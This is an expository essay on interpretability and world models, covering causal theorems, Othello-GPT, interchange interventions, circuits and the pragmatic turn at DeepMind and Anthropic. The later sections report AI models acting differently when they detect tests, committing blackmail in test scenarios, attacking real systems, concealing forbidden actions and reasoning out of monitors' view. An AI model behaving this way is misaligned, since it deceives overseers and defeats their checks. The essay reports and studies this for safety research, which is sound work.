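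The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter anything in the environment that affects the payoff, which is true of a forecast but not of a move in chess. A follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that do have such effects. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on how likely the various states of the environment are, and that the researcher knows the payoffs and which variables are relevant. It does not hold in a few finely balanced environments.

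The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with every way of resetting or shifting each relevant variable, and with every random mixture of these changes. No finite set of tests could establish this directly. The theorem also does not apply to a network that is accurate on only one kind of data, such as the one that predicted planetary paths without any tendency toward Newtonian mechanics. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not show how much.

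### Agents that pursue long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have a world model. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probability that each action, taken in each state of the environment, leads to each possible next state. For such agents, the proof contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

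Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can see the whole state. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is a kind of failure rate. If the true probability of some transition is *P*, the researcher can then recover it from the agent's policy with

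error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a transition has a probability of 0.7 and the agent's failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and about 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned a good deal, even if it often fails. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error may be large compared with the probability.

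The proof again relies on a choice between two options. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door, and a researcher wants to know how often. The agent must press the button ten times, and it can achieve its goal if the door opens at most *r* times or if it opens more than *r* times. Its choice of action commits it to one of these results, so a capable agent picks the more likely one. If the true probability is 0.7, the best choice is "more than six" when *r* is six (a 65% chance) and "at most seven" when *r* is seven (a 62% chance). A researcher who sees the agent's choice change between these two values can conclude that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow the range.

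Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals.

Some kinds of success do not require this knowledge. An agent that needs only the best immediate result can choose the action most likely to produce it without knowing how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if it never makes a mistake. An agent can also be good at long goals without knowing which of two features of its environment affects the other, if the two change together. An agent that has to cope with changes to either feature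 does need to know. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

### What the theorems leave open

Both proofs use only the agent's policy. Two agents with the same policy therefore yield the same world model, even if their internal workings differ. One agent might store an estimate of how often the button opens the door and calculate with it. Another might look up the right action for each situation and goal in a table that doesn't include the probability. The researcher's procedure would recover 0.7 from both.

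The table is a rival of the kind that Hipparchus found for the sun's path. It is consistent with the theorems, which concern the information in a policy. Richens and colleagues state that their result does not show how an agent uses its world model, or whether the agent plans with that model at all. The theorems do rule out any mechanism that lacks that information. However a network stores what it has learned, if it meets their conditions, it cannot be relying on correlations that would fail under the changes or goals in question.

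Richens and Everitt hope that scientists could use such results to learn from networks that outperform existing theories. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is more doubtful, arguing that probes and interventions may show that a network uses certain information without giving people a representation they can reason with. His objection is weaker against the procedures in these proofs, because they produce ordinary causal diagrams and probabilities. But a scientist could trust the result only after establishing that the network meets the theorem's conditions, which would be difficult in a field with no good theory.

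### Othello-GPT

The best-known experimental case for learned world models began with *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole arrangement of the board.

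Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no rules or picture of the board, and learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network on data with no games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

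This success ruled out simple memorisation of games but did not show what the network had learned. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with their own layer of artificial neurons were wrong on only 1.7% at the network layer where they did best. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so most of its accuracy came from what the network had learned rather than from the probe's own capacity.

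The network might still have held this information without using it. Li and colleagues tested this by altering the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. In another thousand tests, they used boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards by seeing them in training.

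Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network by training linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The earlier linear probes had failed because a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum could pick out black discs throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues could also change the colour of a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. Li and colleagues were right that the network represented the board, but they concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear because of the labels they had chosen.

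Smaller networks show why the interventions matter more than the predictions or the probes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a network with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from its first layer about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. But altering the board representation did not change its moves as expected if it were using that information. In a network with four layers, the same kind of intervention worked. A researcher who had only the move predictions and the first-layer probes would have had little reason to suspect this difference.

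Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from interventions can be circular. An agent that responds correctly to every change in its world model must already have a causal model, so a researcher who assumes that it will respond consistently has assumed the conclusion. In the Othello experiments, however, researchers found consistency by testing for it, and the one-layer network failed the test.

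*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and found that they learned similar features of the board. This makes the original finding less likely to be peculiar to one network, though it does not show that all seven models use those features in the same way.

Even in the original network, the board representation does not account for every move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it may use a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet altering the board representation still changed the network's moves at this stage, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network may therefore have more than one way of finding a legal move, or it may make a quick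 guess in its early layers and correct it later using the board representation.

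## The view that mechanism is shown only by intervening inside the network

Probes had found board information in the one-layer Othello network, but only interventions revealed that the network apparently made little use of it. Some philosophers and many interpretability researchers conclude from cases like this one that evidence for a mechanism has to come from changing a system's parts and observing what happens, because a mechanism is a causal structure.

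### From fitting a phenomenon to explaining it

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known statement of the view that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a final one. When one nerve cell signals another, for example, the first releases a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the second. Anyone who knows these steps can work out how to stop the signal, for instance by blocking the receptors. Such an explanation does not have to say what matter ultimately is, so Duhem's objection to metaphysics in physics does not apply to it.

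In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) argues that a scientific model can be useful without explaining anything. Some models only summarise data. Others describe parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, which he calls a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation describes the parts and activities that actually produce it.

Craver's example is a set of equations for the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. One of them concerns how easily potassium flows through the cell's membrane:

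potassium conductance = maximum conductance × *n*⁴

Here *n* is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with the voltage across the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their measurements. It suggests a mechanism in which potassium can pass only where four particles are all in the right position, each with probability *n*. Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take the good fit as support for the particles. In Craver's view, biologists could explain the impulse only once they had discovered the details of the underlying mechanism, including the ion channels, which are proteins in the membrane that open and close to let potassium and sodium through.

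In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Daniel Weiskopf argues that some psychological models of how people recognise and categorise objects meet the usual standards for explanation without describing components. If he is right, an algorithm could explain a network's answers even if its steps did not match particular parts of the network. But researchers who test algorithms by intervention usually expect each step to correspond to a part of the network.

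### What access to a network adds

A researcher with access to a network can change any activation and run the network again on the same input, whereas no physicist in Duhem's time could move a single atom and repeat the experiment with everything else unchanged. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which unobserved causes, the usual obstacle to causal inference, do not arise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, add that claims about networks can therefore be tested more strictly than claims about brains, economies or the weather.

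The main reason to think Duhem's caution applies less strongly to networks is that researchers can intervene inside them. If two algorithms give the same answers but use different intermediate results, a researcher can change an intermediate result in the network and see which algorithm correctly predicts the effect.

But someone who can read every number in a network may still not know its algorithm. A technician could record the state of every transistor in a computer while it sorted a list and still not know whether it was running selection sort or merge sort. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that the quantities that matter in a network's computation are generally not single weights or units. Researchers have to posit these quantities, much as physicists posited subatomic particles, before they can use their access to the network to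 test the hypothesis as often as they like.

There may also be more than one correct way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues compare this with the life sciences, where one biologist may treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step in a mechanism while another studies the ion channels that make it fire. Neither description is more mechanistic than the other.

### Testing whether a network adds two of three numbers first

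Geiger and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 (*a*, *b* and *c*) and outputs their sum. A person might add *a* and *b* first, and then add *c*. To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher guesses that a group of units, L, holds the value of *a* + *b*, and tests the guess with an interchange intervention.

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
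2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. If the guess is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite L with the recorded activations and let the rest of the computation proceed.
4. Make the matching change to the algorithm by replacing 1 + 2 with 4 + 5. The algorithm then adds the original 3 and gives 12.

The network passes if it also outputs 12. It never outputs 12 for (1, 2, 3) in an ordinary run, so no record of its ordinary outputs could provide the same evidence.

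A single success is weak evidence, however, because each number in this source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base. The network would also output 12 if L held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*. A less regular source, such as (5, 9, 4), gives a different output for each possibility. The table shows these outputs for the base input (1, 2, 3) after the swap.

| What L contributes to the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (5, 9, 4) |
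|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 10 |
| *b* | 9 | 13 |
| *c* | 9 | 7 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 |

The network has a thousand possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source. To prove that the network implements the algorithm, the researcher needs agreement on every pair, and on a similar set of swaps at the place that holds *c*.

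Even then, L might hold *a* and *b* as two separate numbers, which the network adds only at the end. Overwriting L would replace both, so the output would still be 17. The researcher can check this by looking for a smaller part of L that holds only *a*. If swapping that part gives 10, the network has not yet added the two numbers at L.

A probe could not replace these experiments, because it might read *a* + *b* perfectly from units that have no influence on the output. An interchange intervention on those units would leave the output at 6. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe is misleading in a similar way.

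### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

The theory behind this test treats the network and the algorithm as two causal systems. Each is a list of variables with a rule for calculating every variable from its causes. A network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and there may be millions of them. The adding algorithm has only five: *a*, *b*, *c*, the intermediate sum and the final sum.

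An alignment connects the two systems. For each variable in the algorithm, it specifies a group of variables in the network and a way of translating their values into a value of the algorithm's variable. The groups may not overlap, and the alignment can leave some of the network out. In the definition of Geiger and colleagues (2023), the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every intervention *i* on the network that corresponds to an intervention *j* on the algorithm,

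translation of (network after *i*) = algorithm after *j*.

A researcher can change the network and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm, and will get the same result either way.

Trained networks seldom meet this condition exactly, so researchers usually report how close they come:

interchange accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested.

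According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm abstracts the network exactly if the score is 100%, and approximately if it is lower. A perfect score on a sample of swaps is good evidence for exact abstraction, but exact abstraction also requires a match on the untested swaps.

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues note that interchange accuracy is then the proportion of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Predictive fit is therefore a special case of interchange accuracy, restricted to swaps that cannot reveal anything about the network's interior.

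Networks often spread a quantity over many units that also carry other quantities, so swapping whole units would disturb those too. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, learns a rotation of the activations, which describes them along new axes and concentrates the quantity on a few of them. The researcher then swaps only the values along those few axes. Because the search selects axes that make the network agree with the proposed algorithm, a fair test needs inputs that the search did not use.

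In 2021 Geiger and colleagues tried interchange interventions on two networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not every" in tricky ways. Both networks were right on more than 99% of the training sentences. On new sentences, BERT, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, scored 88.5%, and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46.3%. The interventions showed that BERT partly followed the algorithm that had generated the correct answers, which works out the relations between short phrases and then combines them. They showed no sign that the LSTM did. Accuracy on the training sentences could not have revealed this difference, although accuracy on new sentences did suggest that the networks worked differently.

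### What a partial score means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the three-number test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They trained it further until it could correctly add any three numbers from 1 to 10. Then they used distributed alignment search to find which intermediate results each layer held.

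Up to the fourth layer, they could still swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added any of them. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. In between, the hypothesis that the network had added the first two numbers was more accurate than the hypotheses for the other two pairs. This is probably because GPT-2 small cannot use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so it can combine the second number with the first before it reaches the third. But none of the three hypotheses was fully accurate in these layers.

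Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a score of 70%. The proposed algorithm might be a mostly right description of the network or a completely misleading one. A hypothesis can also easily score higher by claiming less. For example, the hypothesis that each layer contains enough information to determine the final sum passed every test, but it doesn't specify how the network adds.

They suggest letting different algorithms apply to different inputs. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions. In one comparison, no single hypothesis accounted for even half of them with perfect accuracy, while a combination of two accounted for 88%. But a program had assigned the expressions to hypotheses after checking which swaps succeeded, so the perfect accuracy is partly a result of this selection. A rule that fixed in advance which hypothesis applied to which expressions would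 be more convincing.

### The indirect-object circuit

Other researchers start from a behaviour and look for the components that produce it, without first writing down a complete algorithm. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) traces this approach to causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to follow gender bias through the layers of a transformer.

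The best-known circuit of this kind comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the scores, or logits, that the network gives to the two names. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The network gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of a sample of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task to test new methods, reports an accuracy of about 80% by a different measure.

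They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. One at a time, they replaced each attention head's activations with its activations on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for a large change in the logit difference. They then repeated this to find the heads that influenced those already found. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 heads. Some of these detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

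Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the right name to the output, did so once the name movers were gone. This complicates the logic of the physiologist who cuts a nerve root. A component may produce most of the result in a normal run even though the network performs almost as well without it.

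They put the circuit through three tests. For *faithfulness*, they kept the circuit and replaced every other head's output with an average taken from sentences with three unrelated names. If F stands for the average logit difference,

faithfulness gap = |F(whole network) − F(circuit alone)|.

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the network's performance. The MLPs stayed in place throughout, and the network could not do the task without them, so these heads are not the whole mechanism.

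*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the network uses for the task. Suppose a network has two identical circuits and either is enough. One of them alone would pass the faithfulness test. If a researcher removed that circuit from the network, however, the other would still do the task, which shows that the description had left something out. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads, *K*, from the circuit and from the network and compared the results:

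incompleteness = |F(circuit without *K*) − F(network without *K*)|.

There are over 67 million ways to choose a set from 26 heads, so they could test only some of them. The gap was small when they chose heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for sets that would make it large, they found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (That this matches the figure for faithfulness is a coincidence.)

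*Minimality* requires every part of the circuit to matter. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing that head as well would clearly change the score. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, though some changed it by little more than that.

A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It lacked the backup heads and some heads that lower the score of the right name. Its faithfulness gap was only about 0.1, so it reproduced the network's performance more closely than the full circuit did, but it did much worse when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random. Judging by predictive fit alone would have favoured the less complete circuit. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness,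 which requires the same intermediate steps.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to make the network fail. If the network finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should make errors more likely. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the network ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. The result still supports their account, because the circuit gave them a reason to expect the failure in a kind of sentence they had not used to find the circuit.

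### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels, or rungs, of causal questions. The first rung, association, covers what goes together. The second, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes something, and the third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence on one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

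Their main example is refusal, a language model's declining to answer a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | A positive answer supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to cause refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the network refuses? | The activations affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only route, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
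| Counterfactual | Would the network have refused this prompt if the activations had been different? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Suppose an early layer detects that a request is violent. This might change the activations in a later layer and also, by a separate route, cause the model to refuse. A probe on the later layer would then predict refusal well, but changing that layer's activations would have no effect on the refusal.

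Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify. This is true in medicine, where no doctor can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change only one activation the second time, keeping any random choices the same. This directly answers the counterfactual question for that change and that prompt. It is much harder to show that no other component could have produced the same result.

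They also stress that what researchers can learn depends on the interactions available to them. Two iron filings, one magnetised and the other not, may look and weigh the same, so researchers can tell them apart only with a magnet. Kepler had made a similar point about rival hypotheses in astronomy. Interventions inside a network can likewise reveal differences between mechanisms that otherwise look the same, but some different mechanisms may still respond to those interventions in the same way.

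### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of each paper's method with the rung its wording suggested. Activation patching, for instance, counts as intervention, but calling the result "the circuit" can suggest that no other circuit does the job, which they count as a counterfactual claim. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one rung too high, and 12.4% of all scored claims were two rungs too high. The share of claims that could be read as too strong was highest, at 64%, in papers that looked for circuits.

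The figure depends a good deal on how one reads ordinary phrases. The coding ignored qualifications, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that failed only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47%. They also warn that the result is not evidence that the findings are wrong. One paper whose wording they considered too strong reported results that several other groups later reproduced.

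Language models annotated the claims, with some human supervision. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of ratings, and people checked 43 claims against the original papers and found errors in 16% of them. Seven language models then rated all the claims again under identical conditions. The share they rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% this time.

The seven models' agreement was 0.66 on the rung of the method and 0.56 on the rung of the claim, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score for the claim was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Agreement on the models' confidence in their ratings was only 0.11. Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident about the claims it considered most overstated, but with agreement this low, its confidence is poor evidence that those claims were harder to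 judge.

The guidelines are not fully consistent either. The annotators' instructions class interchange interventions as interventional evidence, but a checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers classes them as counterfactual evidence. The instructions class "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist classes it as a claim about association. A paper that trains a probe and concludes that a layer encodes grammar therefore overstates its evidence by two rungs under the instructions, but not at all under the checklist.

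## The view that a useful explanation need not be true

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to support claims about mechanism with stronger evidence. Researchers could also close the gap between claims and evidence by claiming less. An explanation may be worth having because it helps people predict or control a network, whether or not it describes the network's real mechanism. Philosophers have defended a similar attitude towards scientific theories. Two leading interpretability teams have recently made usefulness their main test of research, though for practical reasons.

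### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen, who treats Duhem as a model antirealist, set out constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things and events are true. Someone who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, acceptance also includes a commitment to keep working with the theory and to approach new phenomena in its terms. A physicist can therefore use electron theory to design experiments and answer students' questions without believing that electrons exist.

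Van Fraassen takes talk of electrons literally, not as shorthand for instrument readings. A theory that mentions electrons implies that they exist, and it is either right or wrong about this. He leaves open which it is and holds that science does not aim to find out. Duhem wanted more, hoping that theories would come to reflect real relations among hidden things.

An empirically adequate theory must fit every observable event that ever happens, including those that nobody will witness, and not just the data collected so far. Believing that a theory is adequate is therefore risky, but less risky than believing the whole theory, and van Fraassen sees no reason why someone who takes the smaller risk must also take the larger.

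The philosopher Gideon Rosen noticed a problem for anyone who bases this caution on underdetermination. The evidence to date fits "this theory is adequate to all observable phenomena" and "this theory is adequate to everything observed so far" equally well. If equal fit were a reason to withhold belief, it would also be a reason not to believe that a theory is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen can avoid this problem because he thinks it can be rational to believe more than the evidence compels. But the problem is serious for people who rely on networks, since they need explanations that hold in conditions nobody has tested.

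### Where the unobservable begins in a network

Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people can perceive it with their unaided senses. Someone looking through a microscope observes an image, not a cell. By this standard a network's activations are unobservable too, because an engineer sees only digits on a screen. But interpretability researchers agree about the digits, so we can assume for the sake of argument that every recorded number counts as observed.

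The network then contains no hidden things comparable to atoms, but people can still disagree about how to describe the numbers. For example, a certain weighted sum of activations might be high for every harmful request in a collection and low for every harmless one. Two researchers who have seen all the numbers could still disagree about whether the sum represents harmful intent or vocabulary common in such requests, such as the names of weapons. Van Fraassen's boundary between visible and hidden things now falls between the numbers and the concepts or algorithms that researchers ascribe to them.

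Experiments can settle some of these disagreements. The two researchers could try a history student's question about siege weapons, which contains the vocabulary without the intent, or raise the sum artificially and see whether the network starts refusing harmless requests. The results would be as observable as any other numbers, so a constructive empiricist who accepts an explanation has to believe what it predicts about every such experiment that anyone carries out. They can remain agnostic only about differences that no actual experiment will reveal. Since a claim about mechanism is largely a claim about what interventions would do, constructive empiricism is less sceptical about mechanisms in networks than it first appears.

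### Approximations and their limits

Scientists often use theories they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, and it predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well. Philosophers called factivists hold that understanding requires true explanations and that such simplifications are only tools. Non-factivists think an approximation can itself provide understanding.

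*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations of networks can produce scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge the approximation and test what follows from it. Oh focuses mainly on scientists who use a predictive network to learn about something else, such as a disease, and does not cover networks that generate text. Oh suggests that explaining the network itself may require more factual accuracy.

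The gas law also shows how a truer theory can make an approximation more useful. The law becomes inaccurate when a gas is close to condensing, because the attraction between molecules then matters. Physicists can predict where this will happen because they have a better account of molecules. A researcher who has only an approximate explanation of a network has to find out where the explanation fails by testing it.

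### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind turned to a pragmatic approach after disappointing work on sparse autoencoders. These replacement models rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. The team had hoped the latents would correspond to the network's own concepts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested in 2025 whether this helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a language model. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a network's refusals. The jailbreaks in the test did not appear in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals. The researchers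 expected a probe that used only a few latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so work better on new prompts.

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe on all the activations | Nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt |
| One latent | Could not even fit the training prompts |
| About 20 latents | Good on prompts like those in training, distinctly worse on the new kinds |

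Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The latents did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between their sets of prompts, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders did worse. The network might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or it might do so in a way the autoencoders missed. They also doubted whether networks contain a set of "true concepts". The linear probe still worked, so they had a useful tool for this task without an explanation of why it worked.

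In December 2025 the team announced a general change of approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had spent much of 2024 reducing the error with which autoencoders reconstruct activations, but could not tell from a smaller error what the autoencoders were good for. Fully reverse-engineering networks also seemed far off, because networks often compensate when a researcher removes a component, as the indirect-object circuit did, and the newest ones work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

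The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping networks from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's networks that should track progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the network's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks a single direction in the activations controls refusal can predict that removing it will make the network comply with harmful requests.

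Nanda, Engels and colleagues take their leading example from Anthropic, whose language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the company's existing tests. The model had become better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. Jack Lindsey's team compared a single pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a vector associated with this detection. When they subtracted the vector from the network's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues stress that Lindsey's team repaired a test that had stopped working, even though they understood very little of what was happening inside the network.

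But the 8% is informative only if the subtraction made the network less likely to detect the test and did not cause the misbehaviour in some other way. This is a claim about causes inside the network, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe checking it as a core difficulty. The explanation behind the result could be very incomplete, but this part of it had to be true. The example therefore gives more support to the view that a useful explanation can leave out most of the mechanism than to the view that it can be false.

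### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has been hard to reach, while tools that translate internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic already bases monitors for deployed systems on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

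Part of the reason is that recent networks do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, so people who read only its outputs may miss more of how it reached them. The company also has to investigate cases where its systems have attacked real computer systems, tried to conceal forbidden actions, or done other things they should not have. These investigations often depend on what led the network to act as it did.

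Tools that translate a network's activations into text can give useful descriptions that have not been proven true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool trained to produce text from which a second network could reconstruct the activations. The training did not directly reward the text for being accurate. When the researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they checked its findings by independent methods.

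Neither team denies that networks have mechanisms. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and say they would welcome any complex method that demonstrably worked. Lindsey describes searching for the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which presupposes that such causes exist. The doubt about "true concepts" is only a doubt that there is one correct list of concepts to find, and is compatible with every activation having definite causes and effects.

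Van Fraassen excludes truth about unobservable things from the aims of science on principle, so easier or better methods would not change his mind. The research teams, by contrast, changed their priorities because complete explanations take a lot of work and the safety problems are urgent. If full reverse-engineering became easy, they would have good reason to return to it.

### What success on a proxy task shows

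Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations of the network's internals that would fit the task results but fail later. Suppose researchers test a lie detector on a network that always writes "I should lie now" before it lies. A detector that responds to those words will score as well as one that responds to deception. If the network later lies without writing anything first, only the second detector will work, and the test does not show which one the researchers built.

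Nanda, Engels and colleagues themselves use a detector of this kind to warn against relying too heavily on one proxy. In a real case from the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, several vectors completely stopped the network from mentioning that it might be in a test but, unlike another vector, did not make it more likely to commit blackmail in the test scenarios. Anyone who judged the vectors only by what the network mentioned would have thought them equally good.

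A pragmatist can reply that researchers should look for such failures by testing, which does not require a full account of the mechanism. Smith and colleagues discovered the weakness of their autoencoder probes by trying them on new jailbreaks. Testing also meant they could recommend the linear probe without knowing what concept it detected. Claims about mechanism rest on limited experiments too, so they may also fail in new conditions. A researcher who has found a circuit on one set of sentences still has to check it on others.

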